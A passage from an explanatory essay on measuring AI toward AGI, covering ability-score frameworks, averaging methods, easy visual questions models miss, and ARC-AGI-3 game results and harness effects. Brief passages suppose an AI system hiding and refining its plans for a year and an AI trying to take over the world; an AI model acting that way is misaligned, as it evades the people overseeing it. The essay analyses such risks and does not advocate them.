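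Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which most major IQ tests now draw on. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests that the same people did well on. If people who recall stories well usually recall lists well too, but aren't necessarily good at rotating shapes in their minds, then memory and spatial ability are probably separate abilities.

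Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from this tradition and gave each one 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
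| Working memory | Reversing a list just heard | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Counting people in a photograph | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
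| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has parts that are scored separately. GPT-5 got all 4 points for recognising speech, for example, but none for hearing whether two made-up words rhyme, keeping a rhythm or judging which note in a tune is wrong. In reasoning, it did not get the one point for adaptation, which testers can measure with a card-sorting game. The player sorts cards by an unstated rule, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes.

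These scores are for models that are now old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it does not show how much of the remaining gap newer models have closed. After OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that GPT-6 Astra might count as AGI, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with many proposed tests of general intelligence. No test is generally accepted, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions.

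The figure of 57 is also less exact than it looks. The framework lists tasks rather than setting a fixed exam, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals. The examples are all in English, and the equal weights are a choice. Full marks would require mastering everything on the list, which many well-educated adults would not achieve, so 57 doesn't mean that GPT-5 has 57 per cent of an ordinary graduate's abilities.

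### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 fell 43 points short of full marks. It lost 10 of those points on storing long-term memories and 23 on visual processing, auditory processing, speed, and working memory for sights and sounds. It got full marks on working memory for text. The largest group of failures therefore involves perceiving the world and responding to it quickly, much more than thinking about material that is already in words.

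*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives some evidence that part of the score models lost for reasoning was due to poor vision. Khoja also co-wrote the AGI definition. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test, people pick the shape that completes a pattern. Leading models did worse than most people when shown the pictures, but when the same problems were described in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that models did much worse on another set of visual puzzles when the grids were enlarged, a change that left the logic the same and that a person would hardly notice.

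Some of the visual gaps were closing. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent a year later, against 88.9 per cent for people. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where it is in a space, the same two models scored 38.8 and 59.7 per cent. But the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can judge if a filmed event is physically possible.

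GPT-5 earned its 4 points for retrieving memories by quickly producing ideas and names from what it had learned in training. It got none for avoiding invented facts. On SimpleQA, a test of very specific questions in which the model can't look anything up, it gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions. Khoja and Hiscott note that Anthropic's models invented answers far less often, partly because a model can do well by admitting that it doesn't know.

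They conclude that ordinary engineering will probably fill every gap except the storage of new memories, which needs a breakthrough about as big as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. This is a judgement by people close to the field, not a measurement, but it bears on step 3 of the sceptical argument, that AI's limits will not go away soon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and the score for hearing from 0 to 6, while the scores for memory storage and speed did not change.

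### How averaging changes the result

In an ordinary average, a high score in mathematics can make up for a zero in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that being good at algebra doesn't make up for a person's inability to form memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their own total has this problem. They write that a system with 90 points and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total.

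Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores for the n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p at 1, this is the ordinary average. With p at −1, it is the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. The formula breaks down when p is 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root. The final measure is the average height of the curve as p runs from −1 to 1:

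AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Suppose a system has just two abilities. The table works through three systems, the first two of which have the same ordinary average.

| | Scores of 62.5 and 62.5 | Scores of 100 and 25 | Scores of 100 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 50 |
| p = 0.5 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 25 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 62.5 | 50 | about 0 |
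| p = −0.5 | 62.5 | 44.4 | about 0 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 62.5 | 40 | about 0 |
| Coherence measure | 62.5 | about 50 | about 12 |

The harmonic mean of 100 and 25 is 2 / (1/100 + 1/25), or 40. The balanced system scores 62.5 whatever the value of p, while the lopsided system's score falls by a fifth on the coherence measure.

The measure gives GPT-4 about 7 per cent and GPT-5 about 24 per cent when applied to the ten abilities. Fourati based the GPT-5 figure on an earlier total of 58. The scores that add up to 57 give about 23 per cent.

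That is less than half the ordinary average, but much of the drop comes from GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories. Because dividing by zero is impossible, Fourati replaces a score of zero with a tiny positive constant. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent for storing memories, its ordinary average would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would have jumped from about 23 to 36. With 30 per cent, its ordinary average would be 60 and its coherence score 54. The measure is therefore very sensitive to the difference between no ability and almost none, which is what a rough grading scheme is worst at detecting.

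Fourati argues that 24 per cent is more realistic because GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent, depending on the version, on a hard set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, and how closely they match depends on which puzzles are used.

The better average depends on its purpose. An employer who wants a system to do an office worker's whole job for a year needs all or nearly all the abilities, so a measure that penalises gaps makes sense. Somebody worried about harm has less reason to use it. Fourati stops at p = 1, but the formula also works for larger values, which give more weight to strengths. As p grows, the result approaches the system's single best score, which is 100 per cent for GPT-5. Neither extreme is a good measure of danger, because each kind of harm requires a particular set of abilities, and an average of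 all ten can't show whether a system has them.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. They define several kinds of AI that matter for security, including AI able to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and AI able to run sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. They write that these may arrive before or after AGI. So they treat a low AGI score as compatible with serious danger, even though their paper gives the clearest evidence for step 1.

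### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind published a rival list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, complain that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. They name eight basic faculties:

- perception, which takes in information from the senses
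- generation, which produces speech, text or movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The main additions to the earlier list are attention, metacognition and a separate category for social understanding. Metacognition matters because a system that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can stop and ask. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed everywhere, but they don't count it among the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

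They propose testing in three stages:

1. Testers give the AI system a wide set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers can't have been in the training data, and an independent party should check them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least a secondary education.
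3. Testers work out what share of the people the system beats on each faculty, and draw up a profile.

A system below the median person on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Percentiles are easier to interpret than a score out of 100 because they compare the system with real people rather than a hypothetical graduate with full marks.

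Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues in what they test. A model may look up a fact on the web because its own memory is unreliable, or keep a whole project in its working memory because it can't store anything. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. That is better for judging risk, since a criminal with a chatbot also has its search engine, though Hendrycks and colleagues' approach is more useful for finding out what a model lacks.

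The paper profiles only three made-up systems. To profile real ones, DeepMind needed tests that did not yet exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post announcing the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Learning, the ability in which models looked weakest in 2025, was therefore also among the hardest to measure.

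### Easy questions that leading models still miss

Kelly and Burnell also helped produce a more modest test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). It has 544 questions that most people can answer without any expertise. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

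Each starting question for the exam had to be easy to explain, easy for a person to answer, and startling for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to miss it at least once in four tries. The exam is organised into 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a question.

Eighteen models took the test. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, counting a family as passed only if the model got all four versions right on every repeated attempt. The same five averaged 85.8 per cent by that standard, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4, and the lowest score among all the models was 18.6. The top five passed every family when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to answer correctly but did not do so reliably.

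To pass a family, a model has to answer all four versions correctly on each of four attempts, giving 16 correct answers in total. If it were right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would pass only about 61 per cent of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in a minority of families that are hard for the model, while it gets most of the others right every time.

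Most of that minority involves pictures. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Pictures appeared in 316 of the 544 questions (58 per cent), so models got those questions wrong at about twice the rate of text-only questions, or more. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. That fits the earlier evidence from Raven's matrices, since more reasoning can't recover a detail that the model failed to detect.

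Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had already missed, so a model would score higher than 96 per cent on easy questions picked at random. The test shows where models' weak spots are but doesn't estimate how often people will run into them.

A harder visual test found a far wider gap. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers things people pick up at a glance, such as who has authority in a room or whether a toddler is about to get into trouble on the stairs. Models answer in their own words, and graders compare the answers with human-written checklists. People passed 93.1 per cent, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53.6 per cent at its highest reasoning setting.

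Astra also stands near the top of the profile. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It did less well at practical computer work, scoring 72.6 per cent on a test of using ordinary desktop programs and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating business tasks.

Other AI systems have gone beyond set problems. Kelly and colleagues open their paper with two results from 2026, work on the Navier–Stokes problem and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In both cases software checked the mathematics line by line. AGI Society points out that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra, and that Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The best results and the mistakes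 with coffee mugs therefore don't all come from the same system. But one model scored both 97.6 and 53.6 per cent, a combination that would be surprising in a person.

Part of the contrast comes from how people count success. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, so the model can produce a hundred bad ones first, provided a checker can pick out the good one. Humanity's First Exam, however, lets one bad answer spoil fifteen good ones. Real tasks fall in between. If an agent is right 97 per cent of the time at each step and never catches its own mistakes, it is more likely than not to have gone wrong by the 23rd step. That is reassuring about plans in which every step has to work the first time, but less so about searching software for a flaw, where the agent can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

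### Learning after deployment

GPT-5's most serious gap is its score of zero for storing memories. This reflects the limit on in-context learning described earlier. The weights stay fixed after training, so a model that has just learned an office's filing rules loses them when the conversation ends.

Developers get around this without changing the model's weights. They can give the model a very long working memory, so that it rereads everything relevant at each step, as coding agents do. Or the harness can save notes and return them to the model later. Hendrycks and colleagues think neither is good enough for work that builds up over weeks, because long texts take a lot of computation to process and the model may lose track of what matters in them.

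They may have been too pessimistic about how much the workarounds could achieve. Claude Opus 5.5 kept working on the software project described earlier for 15 days. Better memory within a task can also improve performance substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers can't use the second harness, which makes the higher score hard to compare with theirs.

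Astra may not be able to carry lessons from one task to the next. In those games it sometimes invented its own notation to keep track of what it had found. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, says that the model discards the notation after use and can't build on it in later tasks. One commentary is weak evidence, but we would expect this of a model with fixed weights and no saved notes.

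The more thorough fix would be to let the weights change with experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small module that keeps adjusting while most of the model stays fixed. The main technical worry is that training a network on new material can damage what it learned before. The commercial worry is that many users' requests are harder to batch if each user's weights are different.

This gap supports the sceptical argument about some dangers. An AI system that had to hide its plans and improve them for a year without help would be badly handicapped if it forgot everything outside its notes. The gap doesn't handicap a chatbot used for fraud in the same way, because the fraudster can remember what the chatbot forgets. Closing the gap would also create a problem for testers, who examine a model before release on the assumption that people will use the same model afterwards. A system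 that kept learning could acquire an ability that nobody had tested.

### Do models work as minds do?

All these tests measure what a system can do, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave open how it does it. Some psychologists and linguists care more about how it does it, and they disagree sharply about whether a model that behaves like a person tells us anything about how people think.

Good performance on a test doesn't show how the answers were produced, because different methods can give the same answers. Suppose one child has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 and another understands how to multiply. Both can answer any question from the table, such as 7 times 8, but only the second can work out 17 times 23. To learn about mechanism, researchers have to find a case in which the rival explanations predict different results. This is difficult for a language model trained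 on trillions of words, because it is hard to know which questions its training data didn't cover.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam that runs from school subjects to law and medicine. Rewording the questions without changing their substance lowered the models' accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. The models showed signs of having memorised the text of 72.5 per cent of the questions. So some of their success came from having seen the exam. But most of it remained after the rewording, which simple recall of the original text can't easily explain.

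Marcel Binz and colleagues made the most ambitious claim about human-like behaviour in Nature in July 2025, when they presented a model called Centaur. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. These contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling games and memory tests. Centaur then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and was more accurate than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It could still predict choices when the researchers changed the story around a task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. The further training also made its internal activity a better predictor of the brain activity of people doing such tasks, although the training data included no brain scans.

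Critics replied that predicting human behavior does not explain it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. A theory of human memory has to explain that limit, and a model that far exceeds it evidently lacks whatever causes it. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University changed the instructions so that they no longer described the original task, and found that Centaur often still made the choices people had made in the original experiment. This suggests that Centaur sometimes relied on statistical patterns in the answers instead of following the instructions as a participant would.

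These objections seem right about Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for its use as a tool. Binz and colleagues also used its predictions to find the choices that a simple psychological theory got wrong, and then improved the theory. Centaur doesn't have to work like a brain to be useful in this way.

Linguists have had a similar argument about grammar. In a 2023 essay in The New York Times, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull said that we can learn nothing about human language from language models, because the models would learn an impossible language as easily as a real one. They used "impossible language" to mean one with rules that no human community uses, such as forming a question by reversing all the words.

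Julie Kallini and colleagues tested that claim in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on versions that they had scrambled, reversed or given rules based on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, which counts against Chomsky's blanket statement. Imry Ziv and colleagues later tried a wider range of languages and found that GPT-2 often learned the impossible versions about as easily as the real ones. The advantage for English in the first study may therefore depend on which distortions Kallini's team chose. Together with the doubts that Bazin and colleagues raised about how small models acquire grammar, this leaves a fairly strong case that language models don't learn language the way children do.

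If anything, the evidence about how models work weakens the argument that their foolish mistakes show they pose little danger. Among people, mental abilities tend to go together, which Fourati mentions as one of the firmest findings in the study of intelligence. This is why we form a low opinion of somebody's general competence after watching them fail at something easy. A person who couldn't count the mugs in a photograph would certainly not be able to prove a theorem about prime numbers or find a hole in a bank's software. If models don't work as minds do, we no longer have that reason to expect their abilities to go together, and we can learn very little about what else a model can do from its failure to count mugs.

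## Learning unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI-3 test in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions, and it measures how efficiently a player learns each one. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. With the second harness, it usually needed fewer moves than a typical person who completed the same level. Part of the rise came from the change of harness, and much of the rest came from better models. This counts against step 3 of the sceptical argument, the claim that AI's limits will not go away soon.

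### How the games work

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the test, argued in 2019 that we should judge intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by its performance on particular tasks. A program that plays superb Go after millions of practice games may be helpless at a game it has never seen. Chollet co-founded a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, to run the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) accordingly defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

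The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", so players must rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose.

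In one game, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover this by trying the keys, and to realise that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. The first level of each game is easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it. Later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25, uses 55 to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition. Unless otherwise noted, the scores below come from the games used to test commercial models.

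### How people did

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, without selecting for any special skill, to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game finished. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level.

That is the basis for the organisers' statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can. According to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average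 tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs to learn and complete an unfamiliar task. Every move counts, including those the player makes just to see what happens. Thinking is free, so a model can generate thousands of tokens before each move without losing points. The score for a completed level is:

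S = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. If the baseline is 10 and the model takes 20 actions, it scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for a model that wins by trying everything.

In practice, a model that needed 100 actions on that level would probably score zero. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the median person, so the lowest score for completing a level is about 4 per cent.

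Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of every such game and completed no others would score 6.7 per cent. Models that scored below 1 per cent were therefore either failing most of the easy opening levels or completing them very inefficiently.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best result among about ten first-time players. In April ARC Prize changed it to the median result of the people who completed the level. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of moves, so a lucky player could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. The organisers also raised the maximum score for a very efficient level from 100 to 115 per cent, to make up for a poor score on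 another level of the same game.

According to ARC Prize, these changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. Models scored close to zero at the time, and the effect could be much larger for a model that plays about as well as people. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions and the median player in 14. A model that took 14 would have scored 51 per cent under the old rule and would score 100 per cent under the new one. The new baseline is still fairly demanding because it excludes everyone who got stuck on the level.

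### The first results

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the launch scores as 0.37 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent.

To find out why, the organisers examined 160 recordings of these two models' games, together with the reasoning behind their moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures:

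- The models noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In the paint game, Opus had seen the bucket turn by its fourth move and the paint pour by its sixth, but it never put the two together to copy the pattern.
- They mistook the game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.
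- They completed a level without understanding how. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and Opus kept clicking on the targets.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but moved on to others without trying it. ARC Prize used coding agents to compare each model's reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and had a person check the findings. For GPT-5.5, ARC Prize had to use a separate run that prompted the model to describe its thinking, so this comparison is less certain than the models' scores.

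Scores then began to rise. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 per cent, at a cost of more than $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. At about this time, the organisers also reworded the standard prompt to say explicitly that models could carry notes forward from one move to the next, which may have contributed to later scores.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and two weeks later Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten.

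### Did developers train for the test?

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests another possible reason. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones.

Some evidence for this comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common rules before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says we would expect this pattern if Opus 5 had been trained on games of the same kind, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

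The organisers think something similar happened with their earlier puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a Gemini model that used the correct code numbers for the colours in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although nobody had given it the code. The organisers therefore designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to differ from the public ones, which makes memorising answers very unlikely to work. A developer could still give a model a lot of practice at exploring small coloured grids.

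### How much came from the harness?

The low scores puzzled OpenAI's researchers, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

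In July OpenAI ran the same model with two settings changed. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model generated a sixth as many tokens. The failures that ARC Prize found in GPT-5.5 may therefore have been partly a result of the harness, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will keep reopening questions it has already settled.

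ARC Prize defended using a standard harness by saying that it allows a fair comparison between companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When it tested GPT-6 Astra in September, however, it published results for both the standard harness and one that used the provider's own memory management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

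| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
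| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but Sol used the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, while Astra used its provider's. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. The provider's harness added another 37 points. By this calculation, about 60 per cent of the rise came from the model.

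We can also change the harness first and then the model. OpenAI's two settings, which are the main features of the provider's harness, added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games. The remaining gap between Sol's 38.3 and Astra's 99.9 is about 62 points, although the two scores come from different sets of games. The model accounts for more than half of the total difference whichever we change first.

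A rerun of Opus 5 suggests the opposite. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level with the developers' own general-purpose harness, although it had scored only 30.2 per cent in the official test. If so, a model from July already had most of the ability it needed, but its score with the standard harness did not show it.

This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests, because outside developers presumably had only the public games. A developer who has seen a game can build a harness that suits it. In earlier tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one public game, but its score on another stayed at zero.

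The change in scoring probably had little effect on Astra's result. At its highest reasoning setting with the provider's harness, Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average than the median person, so it would probably have done well against the second-best player too.

The score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with that harness. The provider's harness allows a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. It is also more relevant to danger, since OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

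### Results since September

Several other models have now scored above 97 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5 per cent in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and GPT-6.2 at 100 in November. The list doesn't include the harness each model used.

The leading models' scores still differ on the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2 per cent for Fable 5.2, 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 for Gemini 4 Argon. The best standard score has therefore risen by less than 20 points since September, and these models still score much lower when they have to choose for themselves what to write down. OpenAI's models are no longer the only ones that can benefit from a provider's harness, since Argon scored 97.5 per cent with one.

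Smaller and cheaper models remain far behind. In the autumn, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 per cent and Grok 4.7 scored 10.1 per cent. Haiku had scored 61.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so a model can do well on static puzzles and still do poorly at games where the player has to explore.

Outside the large companies, entrants in ARC Prize's competition built systems that run without internet access. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. It had won a preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the runner-up's press release, second place was 1.4 points behind and third place nearly 12 points further back. Entrants could tailor their systems to this kind of game, so the scores reflect human ingenuity as well as the models' abilities. But they show that playing such games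 well no longer requires access to a leading company's model.

### Actions, dollars and energy

Astra needed few moves, but its runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 for 55 games, or $315 to $905 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. If they finished 42 per cent of the games, as they did in the public set, each finished game cost about $35, including the bonus. At that rate, Astra's cheapest run cost about nine times as much per game.

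ARC Prize also estimates that a player's brain, using 20 watts for 90 minutes, consumes 30 watt-hours of energy. As electricity, that would cost 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents for each of nine games. Astra's lowest cost per game is about 470,000 times as much.

That ratio compares two different kinds of cost. ARC Prize calculates a model's cost from the retail price of its tokens, which has to cover chips, buildings, staff, research and any profit as well as electricity. The figure for the brain covers only energy. If electricity made up a twentieth of the token price, counting only electricity would lower the ratio to about 24,000. That share is only an illustration, because ARC Prize didn't measure Astra's electricity use. A company can also change its prices without changing how much energy its computers use.

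Even in money terms, the cost depends heavily on the setup. Astra's best score came from a run that cost less than half as much as the standard-harness run at the same reasoning effort, which scored 54.8 per cent. More reasoning usually made runs cheaper, probably because the model wasted fewer moves and had to process the accumulated text again for each move. The results are also somewhat erratic. With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, and ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

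### What a perfect score leaves out

Before the launch, the organisers expected people to remain more efficient than AI, with even a model that solved a game needing far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize now admits that this was wrong about the best models. Systems that try everything still waste moves, but once a leading model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. With the provider's harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

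Action efficiency measures only what happens after the game begins. It leaves out the trillions of words a model has trained on and any practice at similar games, as well as the years of experience a person brings. Astra's result therefore shows that a trained model can learn a new game from very few moves, but training such a model still requires a large amount of data.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and few possible moves, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. An agent that deals with people faces changing conditions, goals that may never be clear, and mistakes it often can't undo.

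In a separate experiment, the organisers let Astra write and run programs while it played. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting, predicting patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so this wasn't a fair contest. But AI agents used for work often do have them, and the ability to build and correct a model of an unfamiliar system is useful well beyond games.

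The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

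## Arguments over whether danger requires human-like or efficient thinking

Step 4 of the sceptical argument holds that serious danger requires something present AI lacks. Writers disagree about whether this is an understanding of the physical world, a desire for power, the means to act, or the brain's low energy use. Most of these would matter if an AI system tried to take over the world by itself, but they matter much less when a criminal uses the system or when it does damage while carrying out a task somebody gave it.

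### LeCun on what language models lack

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that the prospect of AI wiping out humanity doesn't worry him "at all".

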